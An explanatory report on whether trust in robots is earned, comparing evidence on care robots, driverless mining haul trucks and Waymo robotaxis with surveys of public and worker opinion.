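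The care robots best supported by evidence do much less than a nurse. Paro, a robotic toy seal, responds to touch and sound. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a trial of Paro with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some received Paro, some the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest their usual care. Paro improved mood and reduced agitation more than usual care did, but it did better than the switched-off seal only at keeping people engaged, so most of the benefit may have come from having something soft to hold.

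The anthropologist James Wright watched staff in a Japanese care home try out three robots, including Paro and a machine for lifting residents. The staff gave up on the lifting machine within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. One resident became so attached to Paro that she refused to eat or go to bed without it. Wright concluded that the robots tended to create work for the staff rather than save it. He studied one home, but a short demonstration would not reveal this kind of problem. Trials in private homes have often been short. Caleb-Solly's evaluation of the Kompaï care robot, for example, included two days in an older couple's own home.

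There is hardly any direct evidence on how far people trust machines with children. There may never be much, because leaving a robot in sole charge of a toddler would be dangerous, and Salem and colleagues pointed out that an ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment with real danger in it. Safety limits for adults don't carry over to children. Pagliarani and colleagues note that how much force is acceptable depends on the person, and that contact near a premature baby's head would need its own evidence. Parents already trust baby monitors to listen to a sleeping child, but they still respond to the crying themselves.

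## Why are driverless trucks accepted in mines, and is the trust earned?

A haul truck can weigh 400 tonnes and could easily kill anyone it hit. Mining companies have nonetheless run such trucks without drivers since 2008, when the first commercial fleets started work in Chile and Australia. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), a University of Queensland white paper, reports that 1,070 driverless trucks were in use worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. The trade magazine MINE counted 69 in China that year.

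China has probably overtaken Australia since then. The Chinese company CiDi has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China (Nordqvist, 2026, *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines*). By August it had shipped more than 1,900 in total (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*). A rival, Eacon, announced more than 1,500 installations of its system on battery-electric trucks (Edstrom, 2026, *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar*). Either company's figure exceeds the 2022 count for the whole world, but these are the companies' own totals and may include trucks that aren't working. Australia's fleet has probably grown too. At one iron ore mine, Roy Hill, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes (The Construction Index, 2026, *Autonomous trucks haul half a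 billion tonnes*).

### How a driverless haul truck works

Before any truck moves, staff build a virtual model of the mine, with lanes for the roads and exact places to load and dump. A controller, either at the mine or in a distant city, assigns the trucks their jobs. A colleague called a builder redraws the lanes as the pit changes shape.

The control system gives each truck a stretch of road that no other haul truck may use at the same time. Screens in the control room and other vehicles show this stretch as a line ahead of the truck, called the permission line. The truck uses satellite positioning to follow its lane, and lidar and radar to look for anything that isn't in the model, such as a fallen rock.

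Most water carts, graders, bulldozers and pickups still have drivers. Each broadcasts its position and carries a screen showing the trucks' planned paths. The system draws a safety bubble around the vehicle, and a truck brakes if its path would run into the bubble. A vehicle without this equipment may enter only with an escort. Workers can virtually lock an area to keep the trucks out. A truck stops if it loses contact with the network.

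Western Australia's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015), recommends that operators separate driverless machines from manned ones where possible, control who enters the area, and consider building separate roads for light vehicles. Under the code, the system should shut down into a safe condition if part of it fails.

These features remove much of what makes driving hard. At a junction, a human driver has to notice the other truck, remember who has priority, and guess whether the other driver has noticed too. At BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, trucks with human drivers failed to give way to one another 74 times in about five years. Driverless trucks never did, because the system doesn't assign the same piece of road to two of them at once.

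The bounds work only while people maintain them. Driverless trucks at Jimblebar reversed into piles of material seven times. A truck can back into a pile that is in plain view if nobody has surveyed it into the model. Some newer sites have also loosened the bounds by letting driven and driverless trucks share roads. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a report for the US government's workplace safety institute, quotes a company that did this because its road network was too complex for two separate fleets. Its system treats the driven trucks as driverless, which works as long as their drivers keep to the plan.

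### Safety figures that disagree

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a fall of more than 90% in the Jimblebar mine's incident rate over the years when driverless trucks arrived. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), the source of that figure, examined 998 truck incidents in the mine's database for the financial years 2014 to 2018. Yet it reports only 11% fewer incidents per million hours for driverless trucks than for driven ones (866 against 968).

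The 90% figure compares the incident rate for the whole mine in 2014 with the rate in 2018, counting human and machine drivers together. The rate fell from 589 incidents per million hours to 51. The 11% figure compares driverless trucks with human-driven ones over all the years combined. In principle both could be right, for example if the driverless trucks had many incidents at first and very few by the end.

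The mine's reported incident rates contradict each other. The yearly rates from 2014 to 2018 were 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51, but Pascoe and colleagues give the average for the whole period as 921. An average can't be higher than the highest year, so at least one set of figures must use the wrong hours or incident counts. The 2017 rate was only 8% lower than the 2014 rate, so nearly all of the fall happened in 2018. The study attributes the fall to more truck hours and fewer incidents, which describes it but doesn't explain it. The mine may have become that much safer in a year, but a change in reporting or an error in counting the hours could produce the same drop.

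The types of incident are more informative than the totals. The table gives some of them, with rates based on hours inferred from the study's figures, about 585,000 for driven trucks and 499,000 for driverless ones. An error in those hours would change the rates but not the raw counts.

| Jimblebar, 2014 to 2018 | Driven trucks: incidents (per million hours) | Driverless trucks: incidents (per million hours) |
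|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 566 (968) | 432 (866) |
| Injury to a truck's driver or a technician | 136 (233) | 3 (6) |
| Contact between a truck and another machine | 135 (231) | 33 (66) |
| Haul truck failing to give way to another | 74 (127) | 0 (0) |
| Sliding or drifting out of lane | 20 (34) | 190 (381) |
| Detection of a possible collision | No such category | 135 (271) |

The drop in injuries is the best evidence that driverless trucks have made the mine safer. Many of the drivers had hurt their backs, necks or shoulders from long hours in the seat, rough roads and the jolt when an excavator drops rock into the tray. Removing the driver prevents those injuries, however badly the truck drives. The three injuries in the driverless column don't include a water-cart driver hurt in a collision at the same mine in 2014, but four would still be very few.

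Contacts between machines are a slightly better measure of driving, and their rate was about 71% lower for driverless trucks. But a typical contact was an excavator bumping the truck it was loading, which is a poor test of how the truck drives.

Driverless trucks left their lanes much more often than trucks with drivers. Some of the difference was real, because driverless trucks slid on wet roads and stopped abruptly when they lost the network. Some of it is probably due to how incidents were recorded, since software can log every lane departure, whereas a driver who drifts half a metre and corrects it has little reason to tell anyone.

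Other counting problems favour the driverless trucks. Pascoe and colleagues at first couldn't find some incidents they knew had happened, then discovered that staff had filed many driverless incidents under "financial" impact rather than safety. A crash with nobody in the cab can seem to involve only repair costs. A company that counted only the incidents filed under safety would therefore miss many that involved driverless trucks.

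In an October 2022 speech that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, BHP said autonomous trucks had led to 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its non-autonomous mines. The mines may also differ in layout, traffic and age. Rio Tinto has made a similar comparison, with about 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its manned ones. Most of the driverless sites are in Australia, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that sites there may differ from those elsewhere in other ways. Jimblebar's rate for driven trucks is about 350 times Rio Tinto's rate for manned sites, because Jimblebar's includes everything down to a damaged fuel hose, while Rio Tinto's covers only near-collisions.

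BHP and Rio Tinto benefit from their own figures, which help them justify large investments to shareholders and regulators. The 90% figure helps the whole industry, including the companies that sell the trucks. The white paper that repeats it was a project for a research programme funded by Australian coal producers, although the paper gives far more space to failures than to that success. The less flattering 11% supports Pascoe's argument that mines need to understand these systems better. Pascoe has worked on introducing and running one, so the argument also favours expertise like his.

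All of these comparisons favour the driverless trucks, and they are unlikely to all be wrong about which trucks are safer. There is good evidence that fewer people get hurt in driverless trucks. It is unclear how much better the trucks are at avoiding collisions, because the largest differences come from companies with a stake in the results and the most detailed study has inconsistent figures.

Deaths are too rare to show whether the trust is earned. None is reported in the Jimblebar incidents or the others that Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe. But Western Australia had only five fatal haul truck incidents between 2000 and 2012, when nearly all its trucks had drivers, so a few years without a death is weak evidence. There may also have been deaths after the period these reports cover, up to late 2026. Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident reports around the world but found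 detailed ones only in Australia. Fleets have grown fastest in China, and a fatal accident at a mine there might not have been reported in the English-language literature.

### What goes wrong

Western Australia's mines regulator publishes short summaries of incidents so that other mines can learn from them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed the 53 that involved driverless haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. These are useful for showing how the trucks fail, but they can't provide an accident rate because they are a small selection. The Jimblebar mine alone recorded 432 driverless incidents in less than half that time.

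Ten of the 53 cases were slides on wet roads. In one, a truck lost its grip on a road that a water cart had just sprayed, braked hard, slid about 20 metres and stopped 4 metres outside its lane. Another truck spun through 90 degrees and rolled onto its side. Twice, one driverless truck hit another after rain. Nobody was in danger in these cases because no people were nearby.

Pascoe and colleagues explain why water is such a problem. A driver can see rain, slow down, and warn the others over the radio. The trucks at Jimblebar couldn't detect a wet road, so they relied on traction controls and on people setting lower speed limits in the system. The controller, who sets those limits, can't feel the road either and has to hear about it from someone in the pit. Sensors that recognise a wet surface might solve this, but a truck without them deserves less trust in the rain.

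The most common type of incident, with 18 cases, was a conflict with a manned vehicle, in which someone drove into a driverless truck's permission line and the truck braked. The two vehicles collided in seven of these cases.

One of the seven was the water-cart collision at Jimblebar in August 2014. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a controller had directed a truck to turn right at an intersection at night and loop round so that it could stop under an excavator's bucket. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked it on the ground. The driver of a water cart coming the other way had a screen that showed the truck's path, but wasn't fully aware of where the truck was going and swerved too late. The truck detected the cart in its path, but at about 40 km/h it couldn't stop in time. The cart's driver had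 minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

The truck was following its instructions, so a faster computer would have made little difference. The cart's driver was on what looked like an ordinary stretch of road. WorkSafe WA partly blamed how the mine planned and assigned roads in the control system. The bounds had changed in the software but not on the ground, and the only warning was a screen that the driver had to read while driving in the dark. Screens caused trouble in other cases too. One driver was so absorbed in a screen between the front seats that the vehicle came within 4 metres of a truck.

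A truck that loses its network connection stops, which is usually safe, but it may start again when people don't expect it to. In February 2019, at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, a reversing truck stopped when the network failed. When coverage returned, its lidar detected a parked truck behind it and it remained stopped, but then it reversed into the parked truck. The company's chief executive said that no failure of the autonomous system had caused the collision, which is hard to accept unless one excludes the network from the system.

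In the next two restarts, people were closer to the trucks. According to Mining Monthly, the network failed at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, and an excavator operator lowered the bucket and got out. The network returned while the operator was on the way back to the cab, and a truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt.

The state mines department's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (DMIRS, 2021) describes the other case, which involved two workers boarding driverless trucks in Western Australia in December 2019. A trailer that provided wireless coverage had failed, and two trucks had stopped. Staff assumed the trucks had lost contact and sent two operators to drive them away manually. The trucks were still connected, but they had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact and the system was keeping the trucks out of those vehicles' safety bubbles.

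Staff then began switching off the vehicles in the area. When they switched off the last one that had lost contact, its bubble disappeared and nothing kept the trucks stopped. Both trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the truck drove past.

The operators had trusted the stopped trucks to stay stopped, but whether a truck does so depends on its mode. A suspended truck is safe to approach, but these were in "exception" mode, in which a truck waits for a problem to clear and then carries on. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators didn't notice them. DMIRS also suggested that earlier network failures may have made the operators less alert to the danger. If so, their experience had misled them, because each uneventful recovery made a stationary truck seem harmless.

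In another of the 53 incidents, a driver may have trusted a moving truck too much. In January 2018, a truck with its permission line showing slowed and began to turn right at an intersection. An oncoming light vehicle should have given way, but it kept going and passed less than 10 metres from the truck, which had braked to a stop. The light vehicle's driver didn't stop, make an emergency call or tell a supervisor. Recordings from the truck revealed the incident.

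Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt that anyone could fail to notice a haul truck at that distance. They think the driver probably crossed deliberately, confident that the truck would stop. That fits laboratory evidence of overtrust, but it is a guess, since the summary doesn't include the driver's explanation. Impatience could also explain the crossing, because people cut in front of trucks that have drivers too.

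If the guess is right, the driver's trust would have been reasonable on a dry road but reckless on a wet one. The truck that lost its grip on the watered road slid about 20 metres, twice the gap this driver left. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues say that a trusting driver and a skidding truck could plausibly combine to cause a death.

### Whose trust?

The mining company decides whether to buy driverless trucks, and it has good reason to buy them because they save money and work more of the day, without stopping for lunch or a change of shift. In Australia the company controls most of the conditions the trucks need, because it plans the roads and trains everyone who uses them. It can therefore use the trucks without needing much trust from anyone except the regulator.

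The workers who share the pit with driverless trucks have the most to lose and less say in how the trucks are used. They rely on the trucks every shift, whatever they think of them. Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited ten mines in Australia, Chile, Sweden and the United States that used various automated machines, and found mixed reactions. Staff generally thought that younger workers accepted the change more readily, but some experienced operators were enthusiastic and suggested improvements. One site seemed to have considerable cultural resistance.

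Some of the acceptance comes from how workers are selected. One Chilean mine interviewed more than 200 employees for jobs with its driverless trucks and chose 80, partly by assessing how much they trusted autonomous systems. Asking those 80 whether they trust the trucks would reveal little about mine workers in general. Selecting for trust may not be good for safety either, given what happened to the operators who approached trucks in exception mode. The training the mine gave the selected workers was probably more useful, because it taught them to predict trouble early enough to stop the system.

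Pascoe et al. (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 employees at a Western Australian mine about how their work had changed. They drove trucks much less and had learned computer skills, but still had plenty to do. They built the virtual model, cleared objects the trucks had detected, called trucks in to be loaded, and invented ways around situations the designers hadn't planned for. Evans (2026), in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*, likewise describes mines redefining jobs and retraining staff.

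Controllers see the trucks' weaknesses every day, so their trust is probably better informed than anyone else's, but they can trust the trucks and still be unhappy in the job. One controller told Pascoe that each controller looked after about 25 trucks on average, and called the work "relentless". In other control rooms, researchers met controllers who had expected automation to make their jobs easier but found it made them harder. Some went six hours without a break, even to use the toilet. Exhaustion is also a safety problem, because the trucks depend on controllers to slow them down in the wet.

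Workers seem to accept automation more easily when they can change it. The NorthParkes mine in Australia successfully automated its underground loaders only on its third attempt, when it involved everyone affected and let operators keep a list of faults and requests for the designers. The operators had the number of alarms reduced, as many were useful only to engineers. Before that, one operator had grown so used to pointless messages that they failed to respond to a critical one. Truck controllers face much the same problem.

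A union could agree that driverless trucks protect its members' backs and still oppose them because they replace drivers, so its opposition wouldn't necessarily mean that its members consider the trucks unsafe. Companies generally told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that automation had caused no redundancies, but retraining current drivers doesn't help someone who hoped to become one.

Regulators can ask for evidence instead of relying on trust. Western Australia's code says a driverless operation should be at least as safe as a manned one could reasonably be expected to be, even when communications fail. Mines must submit a plan for approval and report serious incidents, and they should consult their workers about the hazards. Mine operators and equipment makers helped write the code, which may have made it more practical but also gave them influence over their own rules. The standard is sensible,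 but checking whether a mine meets it requires comparable figures for manned and driverless trucks, which are hard to get, as they were at Jimblebar.

People who live near a mine seldom encounter its trucks, which stay on the site. They are more likely to worry about dust, water and jobs. They may care more about a control room in a distant city than about the trucks' safety, because local jobs may move there.

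The wider public runs no risk from a haul truck in a remote pit, so poll respondents can approve of driverless ones without putting themselves in danger. Their approval also fits the general support for giving dangerous jobs to robots. General surveys of attitudes to mining, such as those by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, measure trust in the industry and are little guide to trust in its machines. Someone might distrust a mining company over its treatment of a river and still expect its trucks to stop when they should.

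## Why do most people distrust driverless cars with a better injury record than human drivers?

Unlike haul trucks, robotaxis share the road with the public, and most of the public is wary of them. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 US adult citizens, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, while only 7% thought the driverless car was safer. Yet Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, has had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

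YouGov asked about driverless cars in general, while the 82% figure covers only Waymo, on streets the company chose. Waymo is the only US operator that publishes enough mileage for anyone to calculate a crash rate, so nobody knows whether its rivals do as well.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo puts their rate at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. Waymo's count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

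Waymo's researchers estimate the human crash rate from police-recorded crashes in the same counties and official estimates of the miles people drive there. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They also count the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the fair one to compare with Waymo's. Because an average recorded crash involves 1.8 vehicles, using the first would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad compared with human drivers.

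About 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo adds them to the human total. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Dense districts generally have more crashes, so this too can raise the human rate.

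The effect of these choices is largest in San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the whole San Francisco urban area, made neither adjustment, and got 1.27. Their rate for Waymo's cars was also lower (0.31 against 0.67), partly because they excluded minor incidents that Waymo includes. The injury crash rate for Waymo's cars was 90% below the human benchmark by Waymo's method and 76% below it by theirs.

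### What insurers found

Teoh and two co-authors did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers. They read the reports of 736 crashes of highly automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would not have told the police about 78% of them. The share was this high because companies had to report even a scraped bumper.

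That left Waymo's driverless cars with 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas. The driverless cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. In seven of the 64 crashes, nobody recorded whether anyone was hurt, or how badly. If crashes of unknown severity are counted as injury crashes for both Waymo and the human drivers, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 81% to 75%.

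Some of the comparisons are based on too few crashes to be useful. Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes. Waymo's later figures include nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared the insurance claims other people made against Waymo's cars and human-driven cars. Claims don't depend on whether anybody called the police. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car, and 90% fewer than cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The second comparison is useful because Waymo's cars are fairly new, and newer cars are safer whoever drives them.

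| Study | Waymo miles | What it counts | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | Injury crashes | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, peer-reviewed study of 2025 | 56.7 million | Injury crashes | 79% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Injury crashes | 81% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25 million | Injury claims | 92% fewer |

The 79% comes from Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The studies share many of the same miles, so their results are not four separate confirmations. It is still reassuring that different ways of counting give nearly the same answer.

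The benchmarks don't correct for several differences between Waymo's driving and human driving. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and slow crashes injure fewer people. But about 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, so Waymo may do more of its driving at dangerous hours, which would make its injury record look worse.

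Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty. Of the 64 Waymos that crashed, 31 had nobody inside, which left fewer people to hurt. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its crashes in which an airbag inflated are also down by 82%. Its cars have also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, who are no safer when the car is empty.

Waymo's cars can also request help from remote staff when their software cannot resolve a situation. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, has argued that a safety claim means little without details of that help. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, objects that Waymo controls which information it releases. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes both. Waymo has less control over its crash data, which federal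 rules require it to report, than over its mileage data, which it publishes voluntarily.

Other people seem to cause most crashes involving driverless cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo that hit somebody and could plausibly share the blame. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 mph to 6 mph, and the child reported minor injuries. Waymo says a human could not have braked as fast. But it was drop-off time, and a careful driver might already have been going slower than 17 mph.

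### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Injury crashes are common enough to count, but deaths are rare, even among human drivers. Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. If deaths happen at random at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

e^(−*r* × *n*)

This chance is 5% when *r* × *n* is about 3. So if a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than 3/*n*. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death, so a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles (3 × 80 million) without a death to show that its death rate is below average.

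In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, did the same calculation with a slightly lower death rate and got 275 million miles. They concluded that more demanding claims, such as that a fleet is a certain percentage safer, could take hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate.

Waymo's cars have driven more than 240 million miles, and people have died in crashes involving them. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, killing a passenger in one of the other cars. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash in the US involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park in Tempe, Arizona, and died after being thrown into the path of another car. Zipper reports that Waymo was not directly responsible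 for either death.

Each death raises the number of miles needed. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one death, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed, if humans average one per 80 million | Miles needed, if humans average one per 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 380 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 504 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 620 million | 352 million |

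Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to show whether their death rate is above or below the national average. With two deaths in 271 million miles, the true rate could be as high as one per 43 million, nearly twice the average, or it could be far below the average. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, divided Waymo's first 127 million miles by its two deaths and got a worse rate than the average American driver's. If there were no more deaths by June 2026, the same calculation now gives one per 136 million miles, which is better than average, so the result would have reversed within a year without another death.

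The 80 million figure is also the wrong one to compare with Waymo's crashes. It counts each death once across all traffic, but a death in a crash of several vehicles counts in full against Waymo if any one of them is a Waymo. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a fairer comparison. In the cities they studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or once per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, and Waymo was involved in two that are publicly known. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time.

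So there is some evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths, but it falls just short of the usual 95% standard. It is also fragile, because one more fatal crash before the end of June would have raised the 6% to 15%. Waymo's figures imply only three crashes with a serious injury or a death on the streets it compares, so there can't have been many more fatal ones, although the figures leave out cases for which Waymo couldn't get the police report. A third fatal crash followed in August. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo.

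Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear answer would take about 2 billion miles. The evidence is much stronger for crashes that caused a serious injury or a death. Waymo had three of these and human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be luck.

### What people think

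In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 71% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable, including 43% who chose "not at all". Only 7% would be very or extremely comfortable. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, found that Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

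In surveys by the American motoring organisation AAA, about three-quarters of drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car in early 2017, according to Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017). Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports that the share had fallen to 55% by 2022 but jumped to 68% in 2023. It then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in January 2025, according to FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

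The share of people who would trust a driverless car was 19% in 2017 and 13% in 2025. CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025) reports the second figure. Trust fell slightly over those eight years even as driverless cars went from experiments to a taxi service that had driven tens of millions of miles, so the safety record has not driven these answers.

### People who have ridden in one

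Pew found that 40% of adults who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. The first group made up 5% of adults.

As with the Europeans who had used a robot, the gap could exist even if experience changed nobody's mind. Of 1,000 typical adults, about 50 have ridden in a driverless car, about 930 haven't, and the rest weren't sure or didn't answer. About 20 of the riders and 47 of the non-riders are comfortable with the cars. If all 67 had felt that way from the start, then 30% of them later rode in one, compared with about 3% of everybody else. That is quite plausible, since people who are terrified of driverless cars will avoid riding in them.

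Where people live may also affect their trust. In YouGov's survey, 22% of people in the western states were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 44% in the Northeast. Waymo has driven most of its miles in the West. People there may have got used to seeing the cars, or Waymo may have started in places where people already liked new technology.

Riding in a driverless car probably reassures some people. To measure how much, a pollster would have to question the same people before and after their first ride, or give out free rides by lottery and compare the winners with the losers. Pew's survey did neither, but it did find that most riders were still less than very comfortable.

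### Why people might distrust the cars

Many people seem not to know driverless cars' injury record. When YouGov asked about the advantages of a driverless taxi, 17% chose fewer accidents, while 45% chose not having to tip. Asked what would happen if driverless cars became widespread, 34% expected more road deaths and injuries, and 21% expected fewer. Two in five didn't know whether their state had driverless taxis.

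YouGov didn't tell people about the injury record and then ask again, so its survey can't show how many would change their minds, but another question suggests that many could. When asked which would be safer in 50 years, 30% chose the driverless car, up from 7% for today, and 34% chose the car with an average driver. People who objected to driverless cars on principle probably wouldn't change their answer because the date changed, so much of the distrust seems to be about the technology as people imagine it now.

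Overconfidence explains little of this distrust, though it is a popular explanation because most drivers think they drive better than average. When YouGov compared a driverless car with one driven by "an average person", 65% of respondents thought the human was safer. That share rose only to 72% when "you" replaced "an average person". Respondents felt much the same when they were asked about being pedestrians, who have no control of a car to give up. At a crossing, 61% thought a car with an average driver was safer and 11% thought a driverless one was.

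Confidence in one's own driving is sometimes justified. The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is the right benchmark for predicting how a city's injuries would change if robotaxis replaced ordinary traffic. But someone who always drives sober and carefully is safer than the benchmark, so Waymo's advantage over that person must be smaller than 82%. Nobody can say how much smaller, because there are no records of how far careful people drive.

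In the survey's list of disadvantages of driverless taxis, job losses for human drivers tied with technical malfunctions as the most common choice, at 59% each. Concern about jobs may help to explain why 51% opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own town and 31% supported it. It doesn't explain why people think the cars are dangerous, unless disliking the cars for one reason makes people think worse of them in general. That does happen, but the survey can't show whether it happened here.

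### The effect of bad publicity

Failures of driverless cars get a lot of attention. In October 2025, a Waymo killed Kitkat, a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes the outcry and calls for tighter regulation that followed. Human drivers often kill cats without any such reaction. A month after Kitkat's death, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which stopped on his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes until rescuers lifted it off.

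In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, who landed under a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and the earlier one in Tempe were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the companies' programmes.

The companies did shut down their driverless programs, but the effect on public opinion is less clear. The share of people in AAA's surveys who were afraid of driverless cars rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in the spring of 2018, just after the Tempe crash. It didn't rise after the Cruise crash. The first survey after that crash found 66% afraid, down slightly from 68% the year before, and the jump from 55% to 68% had come months before the crash. That jump may be partly due to reports about Tesla's driver assistance, which many people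 confuse with driverless operation. A notorious crash can frighten people, but it doesn't reliably do so, and a single crash can't explain fear that has lasted eight years.

### Doubts about the unexpected

In YouGov's survey, 53% thought driverless taxis would have trouble with unexpected situations. Waymo's record supports this worry better than most of the others. Zipper lists Waymos that drove into flood water and one that drove through a crime scene where police had their guns drawn. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out the traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymos stopped and blocked junctions. Liu estimates that about 95% of driverless cars' accidents and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for a human.

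American drivers must stop when a school bus stops to let children on or off, and learners know this before they take their test. In the 2025–26 school year, the Austin school district reported to federal regulators that Waymos had illegally passed its buses 19 times, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update.

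In November 2026 California ordered Waymo off its freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company linked the halt to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) adds that several cars had driven into a closed section and that one had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it also stopped driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country. By the end of the month it had announced two safety recalls on the same day, one for a fault it couldn't yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

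The 82% figure leaves out freeways, so the ban doesn't contradict it. Waymo has said it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Someone who feels safe in a Waymo on the streets of Phoenix has good evidence for feeling that way, but the same evidence is a poor guide to how the car handles roadworks at 65 mph.

### Fewer injuries and stranger mistakes

A driverless car can make mistakes that no sensible person would make and still hurt far fewer people, because ordinary human mistakes are so common. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions over the same distance, while Waymo had 15. If odd failures had caused another 100 injury crashes, Waymo's total number of injury crashes would have risen from about 180 to 280, which is still 72% below the human total.

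A better injury record understandably doesn't persuade most people. The teenager in Scottsdale can talk about a sore foot, but the hundreds of people who avoided an injury don't know they did. A passenger can also understand how a tired driver misses a red light, and can watch for it, but nobody knows how to watch for a car mistaking a closed road for an open one.

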